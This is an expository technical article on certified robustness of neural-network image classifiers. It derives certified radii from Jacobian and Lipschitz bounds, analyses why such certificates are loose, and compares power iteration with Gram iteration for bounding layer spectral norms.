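# Certified Robustness from Lipschitz and Jacobian Bounds, and How Tight the Certificates Are

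## Adversarial perturbations, Jacobians and Lipschitz constants

Certified robustness is a proven guarantee that no change to a given input smaller than a stated size can alter the class that a machine-learning classifier predicts. One family of proofs starts from a bound on how fast a neural network's outputs can change as its input changes. The bound comes from the network's Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, or from its Lipschitz constant, a single number that limits how steep the network can be. A smaller bound means that the input must move farther before the prediction can flip, so the proof certifies a larger safe distance. Bounds that are quick to compute tend to be far too large, so the distance they certify may be a small fraction of the distance that is actually safe.

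### Scores and adversarial perturbations

A classifier takes an image as a vector $x$ of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a benchmark of photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $x$ contains 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The network computes one score for each class, $F_1(x), \dots, F_C(x)$, and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. The prediction cannot change while the margin stays above zero.

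Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes difficult or impossible to see could make deep image classifiers with good test accuracy misclassify an image. They took a correctly classified image, picked a wrong class, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network predict that class while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it. They called the altered images adversarial examples, and the change itself is an adversarial perturbation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) also credits Biggio and co-workers, who independently found the same weakness while studying the security of support vector machines and neural networks.

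Random noise does far less damage than adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the network under attack to zero using perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel. Gaussian noise of size 1 per pixel, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable but still left accuracy at 51%. Tests with random noise therefore give almost no information about the worst case. Assessing that requires a deliberate search or a proof.

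### How large the perturbations are

The size of a perturbation $\delta$ is usually measured by its ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. For example, the perturbation (0.3, 0.4) has an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.4. The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest size that a test or proof allows.

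Many published radii are written as fractions of 255 because an 8-bit image stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so one step between levels is 1/255 of the range. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports results at ℓ2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 on small images, and at a radius of 1 on ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs. Work on attacks more often uses ℓ∞ radii such as 8/255. The table converts these radii into levels for a perturbation that changes every value by the same amount.

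| Radius | Image size | Change to each value | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 36/255 | 32×32 | 0.65 levels | 0.14 |
| ℓ2, 72/255 | 32×32 | 1.3 levels | 0.28 |
| ℓ2, 108/255 | 32×32 | 1.9 levels | 0.42 |
| ℓ2, 1 | 224×224 | 0.66 levels | 1 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 32×32 | 8 levels | 1.74 |

An ℓ2 perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values changes each value by less than one level, which is too little for an 8-bit file to store. The same radius also allows uneven perturbations, which can change a single value by 36 levels or 1,296 values by one level each. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows much larger perturbations because every value can change by eight levels at once, giving an ℓ2 length of $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, about twelve times 36/255. Accuracies at these two radii are therefore not comparable.

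Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute the effect of such small changes to the number of inputs. Suppose that a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values and that each weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one value by 8/255 moves the score by about 0.0003, but changing every value by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score increases it by about 0.96. In general the shift is $\varepsilon m n$ for $n$ inputs with an average weight of magnitude $m$, so it can grow with the dimension while the ℓ∞ norm stays fixed. The argument is exact for linear models and applies to deep networks to the extent that they behave linearly near an input. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the time, with a perturbation whose size matched the smallest bit of an 8-bit image.

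### The Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant

The Jacobian of the score function $F$ at a point $x$ is the matrix $J(x)$ with the derivative $\partial F_i / \partial x_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it has 10 rows and 3,072 columns. As a smaller example, the Jacobian of $F(x_1, x_2) = (x_1^2,\, 3x_2)$ at the point (1, 0) has rows (2, 0) and (0, 3). A very small perturbation $\delta$ changes the scores by approximately $J(x)\delta$, so how far they can move depends on how much $J(x)$ can stretch a vector.

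The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches vectors. A matrix maps the sphere of all vectors of length 1 to an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one, and the singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) has singular values 3 and 2. The largest singular value is called the spectral norm, here 3, and no vector grows by more than that factor. The spectral norm can be larger than every entry of the matrix. For example, the one-row matrix (1, 1) has spectral norm √2, because it maps the vector (1, 1), of length √2, to the number 2. The singular values of a rotation all equal 1 because a rotation preserves length.

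The Jacobian describes the network at one point, while a certificate has to cover every point within some distance. That is the job of the Lipschitz constant, which takes its name from the nineteenth-century German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. It is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|F(x) - F(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of points. The function $3x$ has the constant 3. The function $x^2$ has no constant over the whole line, because its slope grows without limit, but between −1 and 1 its constant is 2. Hence the distinction between a global constant, which holds over the whole input space, and a local one, which holds over a stated region around one input. A local constant can never exceed the global one, and it may be much smaller.

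*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states a standard result for functions with a single output: on a convex region, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function equals the largest ℓ2 norm of its gradient there. For functions with several outputs, the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian replaces the gradient norm. Many networks, however, are not differentiable everywhere. The widely used ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, has slope 0 to the left of zero, slope 1 to the right, and no derivative at zero. At such points, the generalised Jacobian is the convex hull of the Jacobians at nearby differentiable points. For the ReLU at zero, this includes every number from 0 to 1, and the largest, 1, is the ReLU's Lipschitz constant.

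The exact Lipschitz constant of a whole network is seldom available in practice, so proofs use a Lipschitz bound, which is any number proven to be at least as large as the constant. For example, Luo and colleagues show that the sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4, where earlier literature gave 1. A proof that uses 1 is still valid, but it overstates the sigmoid's maximum steepness fourfold. Using a number below the true constant would be worse, because it would make the proof invalid.

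The Lipschitz constant applies to the scores rather than the predicted class. The predicted class jumps at the boundary between two classes, and no function that jumps can satisfy the Lipschitz inequality. A certificate therefore divides the margin between scores by the Lipschitz bound, which gives, up to a constant factor, a radius within which the predicted class cannot change.

Brau and colleagues show that the margin alone does not show how robust a network is by plotting it around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. The first is a standard ResNet-56, trained with no control on its Lipschitz constant. Its margin is 10.2 at the image but falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07, half of the smallest radius in the table above. This is a drop of roughly 150 per unit of distance, so any valid Lipschitz bound on the margin must be at least that large. The second network has a Lipschitz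 constant of at most 1 by construction. Its certified radius at the same image is about 0.24, which is enough for a certificate at 36/255 but not at 72/255.

### What attacks and certificates prove

The boundary distance of an input is the distance to the nearest point where the classifier predicts something else. *CNN-Cert* (2018) calls it the minimum adversarial distortion. Computing it exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Researchers instead bound the distance from above and below.

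An attack is an algorithm that searches for an adversarial example. If it finds one at distance 0.5, the boundary distance is at most 0.5. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) points out that the boundary may still be close when an attack finds nothing, since a better search might have succeeded. A certified radius of 0.2 proves that the boundary distance is at least 0.2, so no attack can succeed at a smaller distance. The tightness of the certificate is the certified radius divided by the boundary distance, which in this example is between 0.4 and 1. Dividing the certified radius by the smallest distance at which an attack succeeds therefore gives a lower bound on tightness. A low ratio may be due to a loose certificate or a weak attack.

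Failure to certify an input does not show that an adversarial example exists. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call a certification method sound if it never certifies an input that an adversarial perturbation can break, and complete if every input it fails to certify has an adversarial example. Lipschitz methods are designed to be sound but not complete. A network can be quite hard to fool and still have very small certified radii because its Lipschitz bound is loose.

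The same ordering holds over a whole test set. Certified robust accuracy (CRA) at ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which the certified radius is at least ε. Attacked accuracy is the share that it still gets right after a stated attack has searched within ε. The true robust accuracy lies between them:

$$\text{CRA} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attacked accuracy}.$$

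If a classifier labels 80 of 100 test images correctly, 60 of those 80 have certificates at ε, and an attack breaks 12 of the other 20, then the CRA is 60% and the attacked accuracy is 68%. The true robust accuracy is between the two, because eight images have neither a certificate nor a successful attack. A better certificate could raise the lower bound, and a stronger attack could reduce the upper one, which is why *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) treats attack strength as a matter of how tight the upper bound is. If an attack within ε breaks a certified image, the proof or the program behind the certificate contains an error.

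Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If the network confidently classifies a dog as a cat, the certificate guarantees that it will do so throughout the neighbourhood. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has an unlimited certified radius at every input, but its CRA on the CIFAR-10 test set is 10% at any ε, because the ten classes are equally large. CRA counts only correct predictions for this reason, so computing it requires the true labels, which are available for a test set but not for a new image after deployment.

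The guarantee also covers only perturbations inside the norm ball. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change its pixels by far more than any radius in the table, though a person would hardly notice. Mangal and colleagues address the criticism that norm balls model an attacker who is both too weak, because real attackers can make changes outside the ball, and too strong, because few attackers control every pixel. They defend robustness inside the ball as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, which seems a fair description of what the certificates offer.

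### Other approaches to robustness

Lipschitz certificates have several competitors. Adversarial training searches for damaging perturbations during training and fits the network to them. This makes networks harder to fool, but the search is only approximate and doesn't prove that they are robust. Complete verification takes a finished network and either proves that a prediction is stable within ε or produces a counterexample. The obstacle is that the problem is NP-complete. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a current tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds on the network's layers with a branch-and-bound search. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a vote among the predictions. It works with any base classifier, but its guarantee holds only with high probability, and it is so slow that researchers typically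 test it on 1% of the ImageNet validation images, as Mangal and colleagues observe. A network with a known Lipschitz bound gives a deterministic certificate with one ordinary evaluation. However, the bound has to be small, which restricts the functions the network can learn, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such models have often underfitted even CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10.

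## How a Jacobian bound gives a certified radius

A prediction does not change as long as the predicted class scores higher than every other class. If its score leads by 10, and that lead can shrink by at most 5 per unit of distance the input moves, then the prediction cannot change within a distance of 2. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) used this reasoning in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* to prove a theorem that gives each input its own certified radius.

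### The derivation

Let $c$ be the class the network predicts at $x$. For every other class $j$, let $g_j(x) = F_c(x) - F_j(x)$ be the lead of $c$ over $j$. The margin is the smallest of these leads. A perturbation $\delta$ can change the prediction only if it reduces at least one lead to zero or below.

The proof follows a lead along the straight segment from $x$ to $x + \delta$. The fundamental theorem of calculus gives its value at the far end:

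$$g_j(x+\delta) = g_j(x) + \int_0^1 \nabla g_j(x+t\delta)\cdot\delta \; dt.$$

The gradient $\nabla g_j$ is row $c$ of the Jacobian minus row $j$, so a bound on the Jacobian limits the integral. Hölder's inequality does this at each point of the segment:

$$|\nabla g_j \cdot \delta| \le \|\nabla g_j\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p, \qquad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1.$$

The $\ell_q$ norm is the dual of the $\ell_p$ norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The ℓ1 norm fits the ℓ∞ case because every input value can move by up to ε, so the lead can change by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of the slopes.

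Now let $L_j$ be any number at least as large as $\|\nabla g_j\|_q$ at every point the segment could cross. The lead at the far end is then at least $g_j(x) - L_j\|\delta\|_p$, which is positive if $\|\delta\|_p$ is less than $g_j(x)/L_j$. The prediction has to survive every rival, so the certified radius is the smallest of these ratios:

$$r = \min_{j \ne c} \frac{F_c(x) - F_j(x)}{L_j}.$$

At a distance of exactly $r$ two scores may tie, so the guarantee covers perturbations strictly smaller than $r$.

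For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere and the certified radius is exact, as Hein and Andriushchenko point out. Suppose there are two classes, the predicted class's score is 10 higher than the other's, and the gradient of this difference is (3, 4), which has an ℓ2 norm of 5. The certified ℓ2 radius is 10/5 = 2, and the perturbation (−1.2, −1.6), of length 2, reduces the difference to zero. In the ℓ∞ norm, the radius is 10/(3 + 4) ≈ 1.43, and lowering both inputs by that amount also reduces the difference to zero.

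*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives a shorter proof that uses no integral. If $L_j$ is a Lipschitz bound on $g_j$, then by definition the lead cannot change by more than $L_j\|\delta\|_p$, which gives the same radius. The paper illustrates this with a graph of the lead against a one-dimensional input. Two lines with slopes $L_j$ and $-L_j$ cross at the current point and form a double cone that the graph must stay inside. The certified radius is the distance at which the lower edge of the cone reaches zero.

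### A one-dimensional example

A network with one input and two hidden ReLU units is enough to show how much a certificate can miss. Its score is

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \tfrac12,$$

and it predicts one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. The single score plays the part of the lead between two classes. It equals −0.5 for every $x$ below 0, rises with slope 1 between 0 and 1, and stays at 0.5 from there on. The boundary between the classes is at $x = 0.5$.

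At $x = 3$ the score is 0.5. The steepest slope anywhere is 1, so the exact global Lipschitz constant is 1. The certified radius is therefore 0.5/1 = 0.5, which guarantees the same prediction for all inputs between 2.5 and 3.5. The boundary distance is 2.5, so the tightness is 0.2, even though the Lipschitz constant is exact. As $x$ decreases from 3, the lower edge of the cone reaches zero at $x = 2.5$, but the real score does not begin to fall until $x = 1$.

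### Networks with kinks

Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem requires scores with continuous derivatives. The example violates this at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, and nearly every ReLU network violates it too. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function is differentiable everywhere except on a set of zero volume. The integral along a line segment can still be undefined, because the segment also has zero volume and could lie entirely on a kink. For example, the function $\max(0, x_1)$ of two inputs has no gradient anywhere on the line $x_1 = 0$. But almost every segment parallel to the original one meets the kinks in a set of zero length, so the inequality holds on segments arbitrarily close to the original. Since the network is continuous, the inequality also holds on the original.

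In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) state the result in terms of the generalised Jacobian, for any Lipschitz function with any number of outputs. The local Lipschitz constant over a region such as an open ball equals the supremum of the norms of the generalised Jacobians in that region. Because this is an equality, kinks do not loosen the bound. For ReLU networks, Weng and colleagues instead replace the gradient norm with the largest slope in any direction, which exists even at a kink.

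Software can still get the Jacobian wrong at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as $2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, whose slope is 1 everywhere. The deep-learning library PyTorch sets the slope of the ReLU at zero to 0, so it computes a slope of 2 for this function at $x = 0$. A search for the steepest point that used this value would return twice the true constant. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the chain rule always returns a member of the generalised Jacobian if the network's ReLUs are in general position. For a one-dimensional input, for example, this condition rules out two ReLUs switching at the same point. The weights that violate the condition form a set of measure zero, so a network with randomly drawn weights satisfies it with probability 1.

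### One constant for all classes, or one for each pair

The radius above uses a separate constant $L_j$ for each rival class. Hein and Andriushchenko call it a cross-Lipschitz constant, because it belongs to the difference between two scores. Many certificates instead use a single Lipschitz bound $L$ for the whole vector of scores. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that in the ℓ2 norm the radius is then

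$$r = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\, L}.$$

The factor √2 comes from the worst-case change in the scores. A perturbation of length $\|\delta\|$ moves the score vector by at most $L\|\delta\|$. The margin shrinks most when the winning score falls and one rival rises by the same amount, $L\|\delta\|/\sqrt2$ each, which reduces the margin by $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$. A network with $L = 1$ therefore needs a margin of 0.2 to be certified at radius 36/255.

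*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) proves the result for other norms. If $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for the scores, with the ℓp norm used for both inputs and scores, the factor is $2^{1/q}$, where $q$ is again the dual index. This factor is 1 for ℓ1, √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞.

Separate constants never give a smaller radius than the exact constant of the score vector, because $L_j$ is at most $2^{1/q}L$, and they often give a much larger one. Take a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes, whose scores have the gradients (1, 0.1) for cat, (1, −0.1) for dog and (−1, 0) for truck. At some input, cat leads dog by 0.2 and truck by 3. The Jacobian has spectral norm √3, so the single constant gives a radius of 0.2/(√2 · √3) ≈ 0.08. That norm comes from changes in the first input, which affect the cat and dog scores equally and leave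 the difference between them unchanged. The gradient of the lead over dog is (0, 0.2), with norm 0.2, so cat stays ahead of dog within a distance of 0.2/0.2 = 1. The gradient of the lead over truck has norm of about 2, so cat stays ahead of truck within a distance of about 3/2 = 1.5. The pairwise radius is the smaller distance, 1. It is exact because the classifier is linear, and it is about twelve times the radius from the single constant.

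Separate constants are also useful when an attacker wants one particular wrong class, because, as Weng and colleagues note, only the ratio for that class then matters. In the example, no perturbation shorter than 1.5 can change the prediction from cat to truck.

The drawback is that each pair of classes needs its own bound, and ten classes form 45 pairs while a thousand form 499,500. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a compromise that needs only one lengthy computation. In most classifiers the last layer is linear, with a weight vector $w_i$ for each class. If $L_{\text{sub}}$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of all the layers before it, then the lead of $c$ over $j$ can shrink by at most $L_{\text{sub}}\|w_c - w_j\|_2$ per unit of distance. Classes with similar weights get a small constant, as cat and dog do above. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this version for the radii in their experiments.

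Adding the same function to every score leaves all the leads unchanged, so the predictions and pairwise constants stay the same, but it can raise the single constant $L$ without limit. For example, the one-dimensional network could be written as a two-score classifier that outputs $(f, 0)$ or $(f/2, -f/2)$, with identical predictions. The first version has $L = 1$, so the √2 formula certifies a radius of 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35 at $x = 3$. The second has $L = 1/\sqrt2$, so the formula certifies the full 0.5.

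### The scale of the scores and the choice of norm

Multiplying all the scores by 100 makes both the margin and the Lipschitz constant 100 times as large, so the certified radius stays the same. The margin therefore cannot measure robustness without a Lipschitz bound.

For example, Brau and colleagues compared a ResNet-56 and a 1-Lipschitz network around one CIFAR-10 image. The 1-Lipschitz network's certified radius of about 0.24 corresponds to a margin of 0.24 × √2 ≈ 0.34. The ResNet's margin of 10.2 is thirty times as large, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, less than a third of the 1-Lipschitz network's certified radius.

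Brau and colleagues plotted the margin on a plane through the image, spanned by the direction in which the margin initially falls fastest and a random direction perpendicular to it. The boundary may be closer outside that plane, so the crossing at 0.07 is an upper bound on the ResNet's boundary distance. The radius of 0.24 is a lower bound on the boundary distance for the 1-Lipschitz network. The true difference in robustness at this image is therefore at least the difference between these two numbers, though one image cannot show how typical it is.

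A radius also belongs to a particular norm, and converting it to another norm can be expensive. For an input with $n$ values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

An ℓ2 radius of $r$ therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only $r/\sqrt n$, while an ℓ∞ radius of $r$ guarantees an ℓ2 radius of $r$. For CIFAR-10, $n = 3072$ and $\sqrt n$ is about 55, so an ℓ2 certificate at 36/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.65/255, far below 8/255. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 8/255, less than a quarter of 36/255.

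Tsuzuku and colleagues encountered this loss when they compared their certificates with earlier ones. For a network on images of 28 by 28 pixels, their median certified ℓ2 radius was 1.02, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.036. Kolter and Wong had certified an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of examples on the same network. Tsuzuku and colleagues accept that their method is inferior in ℓ∞ but claim a larger guaranteed area in ℓ2, the norm for which they designed it. Neither result dominates the other, because each certificate weakens when converted to the other norm.

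Calculating the radius directly in the target norm avoids the conversion. The ℓ∞ radius is the lead divided by the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and the conversion in effect replaces that norm with its largest possible value, √n times the ℓ2 norm. The loss is small if the gradient is spread evenly over the inputs. For the gradient (3, 4) and a lead of 10, the direct ℓ∞ radius is 1.43 and the converted one is 2/√2 ≈ 1.41. If the gradient were (5, 0), the direct radius would be 2 and the converted one would still be 1.41. With 3,072 inputs, the converted radius can be smaller than the direct one by a factor of up to about 55.

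### Local bounds and the cap on their radius

The constants $L_j$ need to hold only where the perturbed input can go. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore take the largest gradient norm inside a ball of radius $R$ around the input. Outside the ball the bound gives no information, so the certified radius can never exceed $R$. Writing $L_j(R)$ for the constant that holds inside the ball, and choosing the best ball, gives

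$$r = \max_{R > 0}\; \min\left\{ \min_{j \neq c} \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j(R)},\; R \right\}.$$

A larger ball raises the cap but may contain steeper points. Suppose the lead over the only rival is 2 and the local constant is $1 + R$ for a ball of radius $R$. With $R = 0.5$, the ratio is 2/1.5 ≈ 1.33, but the cap limits the certified radius to 0.5. With $R = 2$, the ratio falls to 2/3, which is below the cap and so sets the certified radius. The best choice is $R = 1$, where the ratio and the cap are both 1.

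In the one-dimensional example, the interval around $x = 3$ stays on the flat part of the score for any $R$ up to 2. The slope there is 0, so the score cannot change and only the cap limits the certificate. Once $R$ exceeds 2, the interval includes inputs below 1, the local constant jumps to 1, and the ratio drops to 0.5. The best local certificate is therefore a radius of 2, four times the global one.

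Hein and Andriushchenko use a similar picture to argue against global constants in general. In their view, an ideal robust classifier has scores that are nearly constant over large regions and change sharply between classes. A global constant measures only the sharp transitions, which may be far from the input being certified. In their experiments with kernel methods and networks with one hidden layer, the local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than global bounds of the kind Szegedy and colleagues had proposed.

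They also note that the region can exclude invalid inputs. If every pixel value must lie between 0 and 1, the constant only has to hold on the part of the ball within those limits. That part is still convex, so it contains the segment from the original image to any valid perturbed image, and the derivation still holds. Computing such a local bound for a deep network is harder, and a later section covers it.

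### Where tightness is lost

The derivation replaces a quantity with a larger one several times, and each replacement can make the certified radius smaller than the distance to the decision boundary. The one-dimensional network lets us calculate the effect of each replacement separately.

| Source of the loss at $x = 3$ | Radius with the loss | Radius without it |
|---|---|---|
| A Lipschitz bound of 2 in place of the true constant, 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
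| One constant for the scores $(f, 0)$ in place of one for their difference | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| A global constant in place of a local one | 0.5 | 2 |
| The steepest slope applied to the whole path | 2 | 2.5 |

The bound of 2 in the first row comes from multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the network's layers, the method that takes the least computation. Combining this bound with a single constant for $(f, 0)$ shrinks the certified radius further, to 0.18, or 7% of the boundary distance.

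The last row shows a loss that a better constant cannot recover. The local constant is correctly 1 on any interval around $x = 3$ that reaches the boundary, but the path to the boundary is flat for a distance of 2 and has slope 1 only for the final 0.5. The integral in the derivation accounts for this, whereas the certificate replaces the slope at every point with the largest one. The loss can be greater when the function has many inputs, because the steepest point in the ball may be far from the path to the boundary. The gradient may also change direction along the way, so that no straight path follows it throughout.

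Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much each source of looseness contributes in a small convolutional network. They compared the certified radius with the radius given by the true global constant, the radius given by the true local constant, and the size of the smallest perturbation found by the DeepFool attack. For an ordinarily trained network, each of these was larger than the one before it, by factors of 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82. Most of the gap therefore came from the bound overestimating the global constant. The median certified radius was 0.012, and the median perturbation found by the attack was 0.97, about 80 times as large.

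The division between the three steps is approximate. The true constants were not available, so Tsuzuku and colleagues used the steepest gradients they could find, which can only underestimate them. If the true global constant was larger than their estimate, the bound was less loose than the factor of 39.9 implies, and the middle or last factor would have to be larger to compensate. The attack may also have missed closer adversarial examples. Still, the first factor is so much larger than the other two that only a large error would change the ranking.

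The middle factor is surprisingly close to 1, given that a local constant gives four times the radius of a global one in the one-dimensional example, and flat regions should also make the gain large. The ordinary convolutional network evidently had few such regions, since its gradients near the test images were almost as steep as any the search found. Hein and Andriushchenko's reduction by a factor of up to 8 is consistent with this, because they compared a local bound with a global bound, and part of their gain may have come from the local bound being closer to its true constant.

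When Tsuzuku and colleagues trained the network to have a large margin relative to its Lipschitz bound, the three factors shrank to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the overall median ratio of the attack's perturbation to the certified radius was 1.72. The median certified radius, 1.02, was larger than the distance at which DeepFool typically fooled the ordinary network. For a network trained on adversarial examples, the attack's perturbations would have been more than 2.4 times the certified radius even if the certificates had used the true local Lipschitz constant. Adversarial training can make a network harder to fool without making its slopes uniform, and a certificate of this form depends on both.

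### When the certificate is exact

The certified radius equals the boundary distance when every replacement is exact. In the ℓ2 norm, this means that all along the straight path to the nearest boundary point, the gradient of the lead has norm $L$ and points directly back along the path, so the lead falls at the maximum rate throughout. Linear classifiers satisfy this condition everywhere, and so do some classifiers with curved boundaries.

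For two classes, the signed distance function is the distance from an input to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. A classifier that uses this function as its score has exact certificates, because the size of the score is the boundary distance and the function's Lipschitz constant is 1. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves directly that the constant is 1. If two points are on the same side, the triangle inequality shows that their distances to the boundary differ by at most the distance between them. If they are on opposite sides, the segment between them crosses the boundary. The crossing splits the segment into two parts, each at least as long as its endpoint's distance to the boundary, so the two distances add up to at most the length of the segment. This case requires the segment to stay within the input space, as it does for images with pixel values between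 0 and 1.

Every two-class classifier therefore has a 1-Lipschitz score that reproduces its predictions and certifies the full distance to the boundary. For the one-dimensional network, this score is $x - 0.5$. At $x = 3$ it equals 2.5, and the global constant of 1 gives a certified radius of 2.5, where the original score gave 0.5. Both scores make the same prediction at every input, and their certificates differ only because the scores behave differently away from the boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko's argument against global constants therefore applies to scores with flat regions, not to robust classifiers in general.

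Brau and colleagues call networks designed to output the signed distance to the decision boundary signed distance classifiers. A 1-Lipschitz score has a gradient norm of at most 1. Where the norm is smaller, the score grows more slowly than the distance, so the certificate underestimates the distance. They cite a converse result that if a smooth score has a gradient norm of exactly 1 on an open set containing the boundary, it equals the signed distance near the boundary. Designers can therefore aim for unit gradients, which they can control layer by layer, without knowing where the boundary is.

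Training can serve the same goal. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) trains a 1-Lipschitz network to decide whether an input resembles the training data. The network learns to separate the data from artificial samples that fill the rest of the input space, with a narrow gap between the two. When the loss function rewards a large difference between the scores of the two groups, the best possible solution gives the signed distance to the edge of the data. A trained network only approximates that solution, but because its layers are 1-Lipschitz, errors in the learned distance make the certificate less tight without making it invalid.

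## The product of layer spectral norms and why it is loose

The certified radius is the margin divided by a Lipschitz bound, so a certificate first needs such a bound for the whole network. The quickest way to get one is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the layers. If the first layer stretches any distance by at most 3 and the second by at most 2, the two together stretch it by at most 6. For $K$ layers with constants $L_1, \dots, L_K$, the product bound is

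$$L \le L_1 L_2 \cdots L_K.$$

Szegedy and colleagues stated this bound in their 2013 paper on adversarial examples, as a way to measure and control a network's instability. A typical layer computes $\max(0, Wx + b)$. The bias $b$ cancels when the values of $Wx + b$ at two inputs are subtracted, and the ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the layer's constant is at most the spectral norm of $W$. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window of an image, also has a constant of 1 if the windows do not overlap. When they overlap, one value can be the largest in several windows, so a change to it counts several times.

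Szegedy and colleagues calculated the layer bounds for AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012. Its five convolutional layers have bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and its three fully connected layers have bounds of 3.12, 4 and 4. The product of these bounds, which the paper does not give, is about 790,000, excluding the normalisation layers. With that bound, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of about 0.000009.

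Most other layers also have a simple Lipschitz constant. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each feature by its own fixed number, and Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, take the largest of these numbers as the layer's constant. Standard self-attention, the main component of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs, so an ordinary transformer has no product bound.

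### Finding the spectral norm of a layer

Power iteration is the classical method for computing the spectral norm of a matrix $G$. It starts from a random vector and multiplies it alternately by $G$ and its transpose, rescaling it to length 1 each time. Each multiplication stretches the part of the vector along the top singular direction more than the rest, so the vector turns towards that direction, and the factor by which $G$ stretches it approaches the spectral norm. The estimate never exceeds the spectral norm, because that is the largest factor by which $G$ can stretch any vector. Convergence is slow when the two largest singular values are close together.

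A certificate needs a number that is never too small. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, introduced a method that approaches the spectral norm $\sigma_1(G)$ from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix with its Gram matrix, the product of its transpose and itself:

$$G^{(1)} = G, \qquad G^{(t+1)} = \big(G^{(t)}\big)^{\!\top} G^{(t)}, \qquad \sigma_1(G) \le \big\|G^{(t)}\big\|_F^{\,2^{1-t}}.$$

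Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Each step squares every singular value $\sigma_i$, so the bound after $t-1$ steps is

$$\Big(\sum_i \sigma_i^{\,2^t}\Big)^{1/2^t}.$$

The sum includes the largest singular value, so the result can't fall below it. As the exponent grows, the largest value dominates the sum. The table compares the two methods on a matrix with singular values 3 and 2. Power iteration starts midway between the two singular directions.

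| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 2.99 | 3.0003 |

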